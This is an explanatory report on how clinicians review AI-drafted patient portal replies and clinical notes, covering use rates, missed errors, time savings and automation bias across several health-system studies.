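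In an example from English and colleagues, a patient offered to send the doctor a holiday gift basket, and the draft politely refused, stating that a health care provider could not accept personal gifts. A comment in the paper calls the draft appropriate, but English and colleagues note in the discussion that the American Medical Association's ethics code allows gifts in limited circumstances. If a doctor ignored this draft, it would be hard to tell whether they had noticed the mistake or just wanted to accept the gift.

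Two clinics can have the same use rate even if only one checks its drafts for errors. Suppose each clinic receives 100 drafts, ten of them faulty, and uses 20, for a use rate of 20%. Clinicians at the first clinic read the drafts carefully and use only sound ones. Those at the second use the 20 shortest drafts without checking them, so about two faulty drafts reach patients.

Ignoring most drafts still protects patients from the faults in them, even if nobody notices those faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and clinicians use 20% of the drafts without regard to faults. They will use about 20 faulty drafts. If they miss two thirds of the faults, as the MedStar physicians did, they will send about 13 faulty replies.

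Now suppose a better model halves the number of faulty drafts to 50, and clinicians like its drafts enough to use 60% of them. They will use 30 faulty drafts and send about 20 without correcting the fault, so more faults reach patients even though the model is better. This is only an illustration, since clinicians probably discard some faulty drafts on purpose and also make mistakes when they write without a draft. Still, a health system shouldn't treat a rising use rate as good news until it knows how well its clinicians correct the drafts they use.

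The AI may also have influenced clinicians who started from a blank page. The NYU researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell for certain from the logs whether these clinicians had read the draft first. A clinician who reads a reassuring draft and then types a short reassuring reply is counted as not having used AI.

### Errors in the replies that patients received

The live studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed mostly measured use, editing, message length, time and staff opinion. Guo and colleagues likewise found that researchers commonly relied on edit distance and message length. No one in the Stanford, Wisconsin, Colorado and Groningen studies checked the sent replies against the charts and counted the remaining errors.

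The Groningen paper nonetheless concludes that its results imply safe use, and that drafts can shorten writing time without compromising the quality of the final replies. Its evidence for safety is that clinicians had to review each draft and that the amount they changed varied widely, which shows that many of them did more than click "send". But in the MedStar simulation, about half of the physicians who edited a faulty draft left the fault in, so editing is weak evidence that a reply is safe. The Groningen researchers did not measure errors or quality in the sent replies.

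Groningen's drafts may also have been unusually safe because the hospital instructed the model not to give medical advice, in order to comply with European medical device rules. A draft that gives no advice contains fewer clinical claims that could be wrong, though it can still leave out a warning. The researchers thought the instruction probably made the drafts less useful.

In *Poetic or Prosaic*, physicians who did not know how each message had been written rated messages for effectiveness, possible misunderstanding and harm. The researchers compared these ratings with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. Drafts and final messages were very similar by this measure, and in the group with drafts, the score correlated strongly with the physicians' ratings of effectiveness and safety. The researchers propose combining such scores with physicians'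 feedback to evaluate AI messages on a large scale.

Similarity between the draft and the sent message would be a risky measure of safety on its own. If a clinician misses an error in the draft, it stays in the reply, so the similarity score would be high even though review had failed. Physicians' ratings can correct for this only if the raters notice what the first clinician missed, which may require the patient's chart.

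In their audit at Stanford, Chen and colleagues came closer to what is needed, because they had the patient's message, the draft and the sent reply. But they counted the errors in the drafts, not those left in the replies.

Reports of harm to patients would be further evidence, but a low number would not be very reassuring. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI might help to draft replies, but did not label individual messages. A patient who received bad advice could not tell from the message that an AI draft was involved, and would probably blame the doctor. Colorado did label its messages, as "automatically generated and then edited" by a named staff member, so a patient there could at least have raised the possibility that the AI draft was involved. The health system could confirm this only if it had kept the original draft.

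Afshar and colleagues did not collect data on patients' experience, which they call a crucial area for future research. A second physician could have checked the 202 nearly unchanged drafts against the patients' messages and charts in about 17 hours, at five minutes each. This would have shown how many of those replies contained a fault that the first physician had let through.

A health system could estimate how often its AI-assisted replies contain a serious fault by reviewing a random sample. If 2% of all replies had one, a sample of 300 would include about six, which would give an estimated range of roughly 1% to 4%. To calculate a miss rate as well, reviewers would need to sample all the drafts, including those clinicians discarded, and find out which of the faulty ones reached a patient uncorrected.

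## How much time clinicians spend on review

Health systems introduced AI drafts to save clinicians time, but checking the drafts properly uses up some of that time. The logs that show which drafts clinicians used also record when they opened a message, started a reply and sent it, so researchers can estimate the net time saved.

### A waiting-list experiment in San Diego

UC San Diego Health ran the first randomised test in the summer of 2023, with an early version of Epic's tool. Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They recruited 52 primary care physicians and randomly assigned 25 to receive drafts immediately and the other 27 to receive them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments did not volunteer and received no drafts.

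In a waiting-list design, every volunteer eventually gets the tool, but some get it later, so researchers can compare volunteers who have it with volunteers who are still waiting. This is useful because volunteers may differ from their colleagues. In San Diego, the volunteers spent longer reading messages than the other 70 physicians even before anyone had drafts.

The researchers measured reading time, from when the physician last selected the message to the click that started a reply, and reply time, from that click until the physician sent the reply. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made the text of replies 17.9% longer. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the change was not statistically significant (confidence interval from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise).

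Before the pilot, the first group took a median of 26 seconds to read a message and 70 seconds to answer it. The percentage changes amount to roughly six more seconds of reading and four fewer seconds of replying per message. Tai-Seale and colleagues planned the study to detect a 20% reduction in time, and the interval for reply time rules out a saving that large.

| Median reading time per message, in seconds | Before the pilot | First three weeks | Next three weeks |
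|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from the start (25 physicians) | 26 | 31 | 31 |
| Drafts after three weeks (27 physicians) | 25 | 29 | 32 |
| No drafts (70 physicians) | 21 | 22 | 23 |

The waiting group's reading time rose from 25 to 29 seconds before it received any drafts. The statistical model allowed for changes over time that affected everyone, but the non-volunteers' reading time barely changed. Perhaps the volunteers read more attentively because they knew they were in a study. If so, the drafts account for less than the full 21.8% increase.

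Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that physicians needed the extra time to read the draft as well as the patient's message, and may have been checking drafts for false statements. They can't have checked a typical draft very closely, because five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, and two of the drafts printed in the paper have 103 and 160. In the group that got drafts first, the cutoff for the slowest quarter of readings also barely changed, from 69 seconds before drafts to 70 seconds after, though checks against the chart would probably have lengthened the slow readings. But physicians may have done some checking after they opened the draft for editing, which would count as reply time.

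The measurements may also have missed some chart checks. Reading time started when the physician *last* selected the message, so if a physician read it, left to check the chart and then selected it again, the recorded time would have excluded both the first reading and the chart check.

One of the printed exchanges shows why a draft can save typing without saving much work. A patient wrote about several things, including a weight-loss medicine that the pharmacy had in a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered to prescribe that dose and promised to check the patient's records for any tests due. The physician instead asked what the patient thought about the high dose and the risk of side effects. The physician also had to review the records before replying that they thought no tests were needed.

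### The same trade in Groningen

The Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed the same two stages in 2024. Its figures are easier to interpret in one respect, because the study groups replies by how much of the draft the clinician kept.

| Median time, in seconds | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
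| Draft opened, at least 10% match with the reply | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Draft opened, less than 10% match | 54 | 100 | 171 |

Clinicians who made substantial use of a draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds before they started writing. Total times differed by only four seconds (p = 0.69), which doesn't match the sum of the two stages because each figure is a separate median. Opening a draft and discarding most of it apparently took longer than writing from scratch, although the paper describes total times as similar across groups.

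A typical draft had about 50 words, which take 12 or 13 seconds to read. That leaves six or seven of the 19 extra seconds for everything else, including any look at the chart. The researchers excluded the 4% of messages with more than ten minutes before the reply began and the 4% with more than six minutes of writing, reasoning that the clinician had probably been interrupted. That is sensible for measuring routine work, but some of those clinicians may have been reading the chart.

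Clinicians in Groningen chose when to use a draft, so that comparison is less sound than the San Diego one. If they kept drafts mainly for simple questions, those replies would have been quick anyway, and the true saving could be smaller than four seconds or negative. However, replies that kept much of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch, so patients got longer answers for about the same amount of clinician time.

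Among the early pilots, support staff had the largest average saving in seconds. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* found that using a draft saved them 23 seconds per message, compared with three seconds for clinicians. Support staff may have had more routine messages, with less in each draft to verify, or they may have checked less. Response times don't show which explanation is correct.

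### Which edits take the time

Some corrections to a draft take much longer than others. Poursoltan and colleagues examined physicians' changes to AI-generated messages and how long those changes took. In *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Xi (2026) reports that messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were more frequent.

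Scheduling edits can take more time in total even when each edit to clinical interpretation takes longer. In a hypothetical example, a physician who makes 10 edits to clinical interpretation at two minutes each and 90 scheduling edits at 20 seconds each spends 20 minutes on the first group and 30 on the second.

A health system could probably remove the need for many scheduling edits by giving the model the clinic's calendar and booking rules, and no patient would be worse off if physicians stopped making them. Edits to clinical interpretation, however, include the corrections that protect patients. If physicians start spending less time on those, the drafts may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading them closely.

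### Faster replies in a slower inbox

The largest study of timing covers Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which introduced Epic's drafting tool across the organisation in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. Adoption was associated with an 8.6% increase in turnaround time, but turnaround time was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool to write a reply.

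News coverage can emphasize either result. Overton (2026) put the faster replies in the headline, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, while Yesil led with the slowdown.

The two results are compatible if clinicians used drafts mainly for easy messages. Suppose that before the tool arrived, one message in five was easy, and that easy messages waited 7 hours for a reply while hard ones waited 10. Suppose also that the tool added 0.8 hours to every wait, and that clinicians used drafts only for the easy messages.

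| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy messages (20%) | 7.0 hours | 7.8 hours, all with drafts |
| Hard messages (80%) | 10.0 hours | 10.8 hours, none with drafts |
| Average | 9.4 hours | 10.2 hours |

In this example, average turnaround rises by about 8.5%, yet turnaround is 28% shorter for replies written with a draft than for the rest (7.8 hours compared with 10.8). Both figures are close to Columbia's, even though the tool in the example did not speed up any reply. Researchers can adjust for message type and other features in the record, but these adjustments can't capture everything that lets a clinician see at a glance that a message will be easy.

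Clinicians may also have answered messages with good drafts first. Turnaround is usually measured from when a message arrives, and if it was here, most of it was waiting time. Writing a reply takes a minute or two, so less typing could hardly cut a wait of several hours by 29.5%. Answering messages with good drafts first would speed up those replies but delay others, without much change in the work involved.

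The tool also may not have caused the 8.6% increase. Patients were sending more messages every year, which tends to lengthen turnaround with or without AI. The study was observational, took place at one site, and covered only about six months after the launch.

Columbia found no overall reduction in after-hours work, and the change of 0.61 percentage points was not statistically significant. For daytime questions about test results, using a draft was associated with a fall of 3.67 percentage points in replies sent after hours. For messages that arrived outside working hours, it was associated with a rise of 4.52 points. Yesil interprets this to mean that drafts helped clinicians finish daytime questions before going home but also made it easier to answer late messages from home. These results depended on how the researchers defined working hours, so they are less certain than the turnaround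 results.

In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, turnaround at NYU Langone was 6.76% faster with a draft, despite a slight increase in the number of inbox actions. NYU Tandon gives the underlying medians as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Patients rarely get a reply within six minutes of writing, so the study presumably measured turnaround from when a clinician opened the message. If so, the 6.76% concerns time spent handling a message, while Columbia's 29.5% mostly concerns time spent waiting, so the two figures are not comparable estimates of the same benefit.

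NYU staff saved 24 seconds on each reply they started from a draft, but they did not use most of the drafts. The published percentages suggest that they started about 2,100 replies from a draft, which would have saved roughly 14 hours over ten months. Spending an average of one second glancing at each of the roughly 53,000 unused drafts would have cancelled that saving. NYU Tandon acknowledges that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

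### Why clinicians feel relief that the clock doesn't show

Clinicians in several pilots felt that drafts lightened their work even though replying took as long as before. The clearest case is the Stanford pilot. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* reports that the mean task load score fell from 61.31 before the pilot to 47.26 after it, and the work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62. Reading, writing and overall reply times did not change. Guo and colleagues' review also found that time savings were inconsistent across the live pilots, but that many clinicians perceived less burden.

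Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less mentally taxing than writing, which seems plausible even when it takes as long. In UC San Diego's *Study Reveals AI Enhances Physician-Patient Communication*, Tai-Seale likewise said that drafts could help physicians overcome writer's block. Marlene Millen, a co-author, said that the lack of time savings had surprised the team.

Clinicians may also be judging the time a draft saves against a reply they would not have written. One San Diego physician liked getting more empathy into a reply without having to type it all out. Typing the same reply by hand would have taken longer, but without the tool the physician would probably have sent a shorter one.

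There are reasons to discount the surveys somewhat. Stanford's clinicians used a draft for only about one reply in five, so a 23% fall in task load seems large for so little help. They were trying something new and had high expectations, and the before-and-after surveys had no comparison group. UC San Diego's announcement said the data clearly showed that physicians appreciated the help and that it lowered their cognitive burden. But the published study asked physicians how likely they were to recommend the drafts and why, which doesn't measure mental effort, and some of them found that the drafts added work.

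The relief may still be real and worth having, since Garcia and colleagues point out that burnout is associated with staff turnover and poorer care. But it does not show that review has become quicker or remained thorough. Clinicians may feel less strain because the draft spared them the writing or because it spared them some of the thinking, and they would probably answer a survey the same way in either case.

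AI drafts do not always save clinicians time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They judged the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only an estimated 8.3% of the content, but did not report significant time savings. The paper explains that physicians remained responsible for the reports, so they had to verify everything, however good the draft was. With only three physicians, this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if verification takes most of the time.

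### Whether a large saving means a shallow check

Promises of larger time savings usually depend on reducing editing. In Dartmouth's news release, Burdick, a clinician who works with the university's researchers, says physicians report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. But a physician who has to edit 75% of a message, Burdick says, may spend more time than it would take to write it from scratch. Both figures are estimates, but the basic reasoning that better drafts need less editing is sound.

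It does not necessarily need less checking. The following times are invented, but the times for reading the patient's message and writing a reply are close to the San Diego medians.

| Step, in seconds | Writing without a draft | Draft, checked against the chart | Draft, read but not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's message | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Read the draft | – | 25 | 25 |
| Look things up in the chart | 20 | 45 | 0 |
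| Write or edit | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 115 | 115 | 60 |

In this example, checking the chart takes longer with a draft because a 100-word draft contains more claims than the 40 words a physician might have typed, including facts the physician would not have mentioned. A physician who checks these claims saves no time, while one who skips the chart saves nearly half the time and would be counted as a success in a report on efficiency.

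A better model might cut editing from 20 seconds to 5, but the physician would still need 45 seconds to check the chart. Checking would then make up a larger share of the remaining time, so a manager who wanted further savings would have little else to cut. Cao and colleagues had clinicians rate how much editing newer drafts would need, but did not time the editing.

Clinicians can save a lot of time and still review drafts properly. Many messages need no chart check, and a physician who saw the patient that morning may already know the answer. Clinicians who save little time may have spent it editing tone and length rather than checking accuracy. Still, a health system that sees a large saving on messages about symptoms or medicines should find out how its clinicians achieved it.

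Two comments from San Diego suggest that physicians don't always have time to check drafts when it matters most. One physician used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, because those patients were less familiar and the replies did not need to be so personal. But a physician who doesn't know the patient is the least likely to notice from memory that a dose is out of date. Another physician, who gave the tool one of the highest scores, described a "worry about inaccuracies that I may miss due to busy workload".

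Nobody appears to have measured both how long clinicians spend on faulty portal message drafts and whether they catch the faults. The MedStar simulation used drafts with known faults, while the live studies measured time but did not check the sent replies for errors. The cataract experiment comes closest. Sharma and colleagues conclude that giving the model instructions took less effort than editing directly but introduced errors. That trade-off does not apply directly to time and safety, because giving instructions was slower and led to slightly fewer harmful ratings.

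Comparing fast and slow reviewers would not settle the question, because correcting a fault takes time. Physicians who caught more faults would look slower even if they had read no more carefully. A better test would give physicians the same faulty drafts, with the chart available, and randomly assign them different amounts of time. Meanwhile, health systems already keep access logs that record what each user did and when. They could use these logs to count how often a clinician sent a draft that mentioned a dose or test result without having opened that part of the record.

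## Why reviewers miss errors: automation bias, low vigilance and workload

Physicians in the MedStar simulation missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, even though no real patients were waiting for replies. A full inbox can't explain those misses, so researchers have looked for causes in how people respond to automation.

Biro and Ratwani offer four explanations from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Biro and Salvador (2025) apply the same four to medical AI generally in *Understanding the AI Wave*, a brief for AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality. The ideas come from decades of work on automated systems, but neither source tests them on drafted messages.

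| Proposed cause | What the reviewer does | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the output in place of their own checking and judgement | Clinicians do worse with a wrong draft than with no draft |
| Automation complacency | Monitors the system less closely because it is usually right | Clinicians catch fewer faults after a run of good drafts, or when faults are rare |
| Confirmation bias | Looks less hard at a draft that agrees with what they already think | Clinicians miss more faults that match their own first guess |
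| Functional fixedness | Stops thinking of alternatives once they have a plausible answer | Clinicians correct false statements but don't add what the draft failed to consider |

### Four explanations for one missed diagnosis

Automation bias, complacency, confirmation bias and functional fixedness could all explain why 15 of the 20 MedStar physicians did not deal properly with the child's possible ketoacidosis. A physician with automation bias trusts the draft about stomach viruses and doesn't work through the symptoms. A complacent physician skims the draft after reading several good ones. A physician with confirmation bias suspected a virus on reading the parent's message and takes the draft as confirmation. A physician with functional fixedness reads the draft carefully and finds its advice about viruses correct, but doesn't think of diabetes.

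The parent receives the same reply whatever caused the physician to miss the error, so researchers can't identify the cause from the replies alone. They have to vary a condition, such as whether the physician sees a draft or how often the drafts are wrong, and see whether the misses change.

Biro and Ratwani use "functional fixedness" to mean the difficulty of considering less likely diagnoses once the AI has supplied an expected one. The term originally had a narrower meaning. In the classic demonstration, people get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the candle to a wall. Many never think of emptying the box and using it as a shelf, because they see it only as a container. Biro and Ratwani's broader sense is hard to tell apart from anchoring, which may be why the Boston oncologists' edited replies resembled the drafts.

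### Physicians with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for automation bias. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references.

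The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% CI) |
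|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group came with sound advice. If the physicians in that group matched the first group on those cases, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was presumably larger still.

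Bad advice evidently still influenced physicians who had taken the course. The course may have reduced that influence, but the trial can't show whether it did because all the physicians had taken it.

### Telling automation bias from ordinary oversight

The comparison group in that trial received correct advice, so the result is harder to interpret than the title suggests. If physicians with no chatbot would have diagnosed 62% of the altered cases correctly, the wrong advice did no harm and the whole gap is the benefit of good advice. If they would have diagnosed 85% correctly, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 23 percentage points. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but measuring it would have required a third group working without AI.

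The mammography experiment that Sánchez reviewed has the same limitation, because it also compares right suggestions with wrong ones. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy among very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. That fall was much smaller than among inexperienced radiologists, but experience did not remove the problem.

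Other studies do have a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below what participants achieved at baseline. This is better evidence of automation bias, because the participants evidently had the knowledge to do better. Correct recommendations helped a great deal, raising the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten according to the paper. (That is probably a ratio of odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold.)

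Older medical software had similar effects. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study in which erroneous alerts in prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall. In another study, clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

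Diagnosing and prescribing differ from editing a text, though. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) examined a task closer to the reviewer's. Six emergency physicians in Seoul each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without help. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order.

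An audit found an omission in six of the 50 drafts. Six physicians had also written notes on those six cases without a draft, and 21 of these 36 notes (58%) left out the same item. Song and colleagues suggest that the items were not prominent or critical to safety. A physician who lets such an omission through would often have left the item out anyway. If 75% of the edited notes had lacked the item, for example, the drafts would account for only about 17 of those 75 percentage points. The actual figure for edited notes is unknown because the audit checked the omissions only against the unaided notes.

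The audit also found one fabricated entry in a draft, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which the hospital tested AI summaries of patients' hospital stays on 100 admissions. Residents (doctors in specialist training) edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior physicians flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-originated ones. Automation bias would produce this pattern. But the senior physicians also rated the AI-originated summaries more complete, so the residents may have edited less partly because they had less to add.

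Clinicians can also trust AI too little. Medical Economics, reporting on a 2026 *JAMA* essay, describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Roughly 75% of studies on the topic found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In Seoul, raters who did not know how each note was produced scored the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts, but slightly less correct (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and less complete (4.23 against 4.34). The differences in correctness and completeness were no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first 50 evaluations. Even so, reviewers who trusted drafts less would not necessarily produce better replies, because they might also remove or change correct content.

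### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

A randomised trial from October 2026 shows how much detection can vary with the kind of error. According to Yesil's summary of the preprint, the researchers assigned 153 children going home from a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. Doctors assembled discharge papers from standard templates for one group and reviewed drafts from a language model that ran on the hospital's own computers for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with template-based papers and 58 with AI drafts.

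Families did not understand the papers better, which was the trial's main question. The groups differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10) on the measure of how well a family's understanding matched the record.

The doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%). They treated two kinds of error very differently:

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Share corrected (approximate 95% confidence interval) |
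|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The intervals are rough, because several errors may have come from the same document or reached the same doctor. But the gap is so wide that chance is an unlikely explanation. General carelessness can't easily explain it either, since doctors who were barely reading would have missed most of the unsupported statements too.

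The doctors could catch unsupported statements more easily because they had just treated the child, so an invented symptom or test would conflict with what they remembered. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation doesn't create that conflict if it reads like something a doctor would write. For example, a doctor might type "NAD" to mean "no acute distress", and the model might expand it to "no abnormality detected". This is a much stronger claim, but a doctor who knows the child was comfortable may glance at it and, through confirmation bias, see what they meant to say.

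The doctors may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and decided that they didn't matter. Reviewers of the final physician-facing records found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 cases, which is consistent with this and reassuring about the workflow as a whole. However, only 58 of those cases were AI-assisted. Finding no serious discrepancies in 58 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and a busy department may discharge 58 children in a day or two.

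Clinicians reviewing portal messages usually have less independent knowledge than these doctors did. If a patient's last visit was eight months ago, an invented symptom may not conflict with anything the clinician remembers, so the 82% could well be too optimistic for portal messages.

Records from ordinary practice also suggest that clinicians concentrate on clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which is separate from their review of portal messaging, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians changed details of tests and procedures in 40% of the passages and details of medications in 27%, but abbreviations in only 4.5%. Some abbreviation edits were a matter of taste, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm". The study counted changes rather than errors,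 so clinicians may have edited few abbreviations because few were wrong, or because they weren't looking at them.

### Why missing content is harder to notice

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific explanation for missed omissions. In this MedStar simulation, medical residents read the physician's part from a script, two AI scribes drafted 44 notes, and the residents then reviewed the notes for errors. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes.

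| Kind of error | Number | Share of the 127 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 88 | 69% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 19 | 15% |
| Inappropriate addition | 10 | 8% |
| Wrong output | 10 | 8% |

One note described an ear examination but omitted which ear. If it had named the wrong ear, the physician might have recognised the mistake on reading it. To notice that the side was missing, the physician had to recall that the patient had given one. Biro and colleagues point out that this is harder if the physician reviews the notes after seeing several more patients.

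AI drafting could weaken recall further. Biro and Salvador describe the "generation effect", the finding that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. A clinician who no longer writes the note may therefore remember less of the visit and be less able to notice what the note lacks. They present this as a possibility, not a measured effect of AI scribes.

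The simulation doesn't give a miss rate because it includes only the errors the residents found. If omissions are harder to notice, the residents probably overlooked some, and omissions may make up more than 69% of all errors.

Reviewing a reply to a portal message is somewhat different because the patient's message is on the screen. The clinician doesn't have to remember it and can find an unanswered question by comparing it with the draft. But a missing diagnosis, such as the child's ketoacidosis, isn't in either text. Functional fixedness would cause the most harm in such cases, and rereading the draft would not help.

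Reviewers cannot catch some errors from the draft and their own memory alone. Epocrates reported that in a 2026 study of hospital summaries drafted with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% had missing information, 20% had factual mistakes and 2% had invented content. Many of the missing items concerned events after the model wrote its overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes. A clinician can find these only by opening another part of the record, as with the outdated apixaban dose in the earlier example.

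Omissions are not necessarily more dangerous than other errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports omissions in 64 of 356 notes drafted by an AI scribe and hallucinations (invented content) in 41. But only seven notes had potentially serious omissions, while nine had potentially serious hallucinations. Omissions may be more dangerous in portal replies, because the most important thing to include is often an instruction to get help quickly.

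Reviewers do notice some missing content. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. They weren't necessarily better at spotting omissions, since there may have been more omissions to find. For example, if a set of summaries has 40 omissions and five hallucinations, a physician who catches ten omissions and four hallucinations will report more omissions while missing three quarters of them.

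Human review can work very well for some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. Speech recognition typically gets words wrong, and a reader may notice a wrong word because the sentence no longer makes sense. Language models' mistakes rarely leave that clue because they tend to be as fluent as the rest of the text.

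### Whether rare errors are easier to miss

Automation complacency implies that reviewers will become worse at catching the remaining errors as the drafts improve. Biro and Salvador describe this as a decline in vigilance when a system rarely makes mistakes.

Even a diligent clinician can miss errors. Suppose a physician starts ten replies a day from drafts, one draft in 200 has a serious fault, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. The physician would meet a serious fault about once every 20 working days, after two and a half hours of checking. At the MedStar rate of four faulty drafts in 18, the physician would find a fault about every three and a half minutes of checking. A physician who checks carefully and finds nothing for weeks will probably start to check less, especially if nobody reports back on the faults that got through.

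The experiments described here provide little evidence on whether reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because none of them varied how rare the errors were. About 22% of the drafts in the MedStar simulation were faulty, and Qazi and colleagues altered half of the cases in one group. The mammography researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. That sequence could well have encouraged complacency, but every reader went through it, so the study had no unprimed readers for comparison.

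The Seoul study is a small counterexample to the idea that reviewers miss rare errors. Only one of its 50 drafts contained made-up information, and five of the six physicians removed it. But that draft described treatment that never happened, which is easy to notice when comparing the draft with the record. Reviewing 50 drafts in one session is also a much shorter exposure than months of daily use.

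A better experiment would give every physician the same planted fault and vary how many of the surrounding drafts were faulty. It would need many more messages than the MedStar simulation, because at a rate of one fault per 200 drafts, a physician has to review 200 drafts to provide a single observation. This is probably one reason researchers use unrealistically high fault rates. If complacency works as Biro and Salvador suggest, those studies make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be in a clinic.

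A better model would usually reduce faulty replies even if reviewers became much more complacent. If reviewers now miss two thirds of faulty drafts, 100 faulty drafts lead to about 67 faulty replies. A model that produced only 60 faulty drafts would lead to at most 60 faulty replies, even if reviewers caught none. This assumes that the faults are equally serious and that clinicians use the same share of drafts as before.

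### What time pressure adds

Biro and Salvador write that people rely too heavily on automation, particularly under time pressure or a high workload. William Small, who led the NYU summary study, told Becker's that people are especially prone to automation bias when they are "doing lots of different things".

Automation bias and workload are plausible reasons why reviewers miss errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that users defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. A heavy workload leaves less time for each check, and probably affects the slow checks first. A hurried clinician can still notice the wrong name in a greeting, but may not open the medication list to confirm a dose.

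None of the portal message experiments described so far (the MedStar, Boston and cataract studies) randomly assigned some clinicians to a heavier workload or less time, so they can't show whether pressure causes reviewers to miss more faults, or by how much.

The trial in Pakistan suggests that reviewers can miss errors even without severe time pressure. Its physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, many times what a clinician typically spends on a portal message, yet they were still much less accurate when the advice was wrong. More time for review might reduce misses but still leave many.

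Reviewers who work fast can still catch errors. In a study in Seoul, the median time per discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 when physicians edited drafts, and most of them still caught an invented splint. They might do much worse at the same speed if the error were subtler.

The small Kyoto trial by Takayama and colleagues, however, hints that doctors improve AI drafts more when editing takes longer than writing. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors raised the average quality of AI-drafted referrals from 5.3 to 8.0, and that of discharge summaries from 6.0 to 7.8. They took about 53 seconds longer to edit a referral than colleagues took to write one unaided, but about 59 seconds less for a summary. Neither difference in time was statistically significant, though, and the referral drafts were worse to begin with, so they may simply have needed more work.

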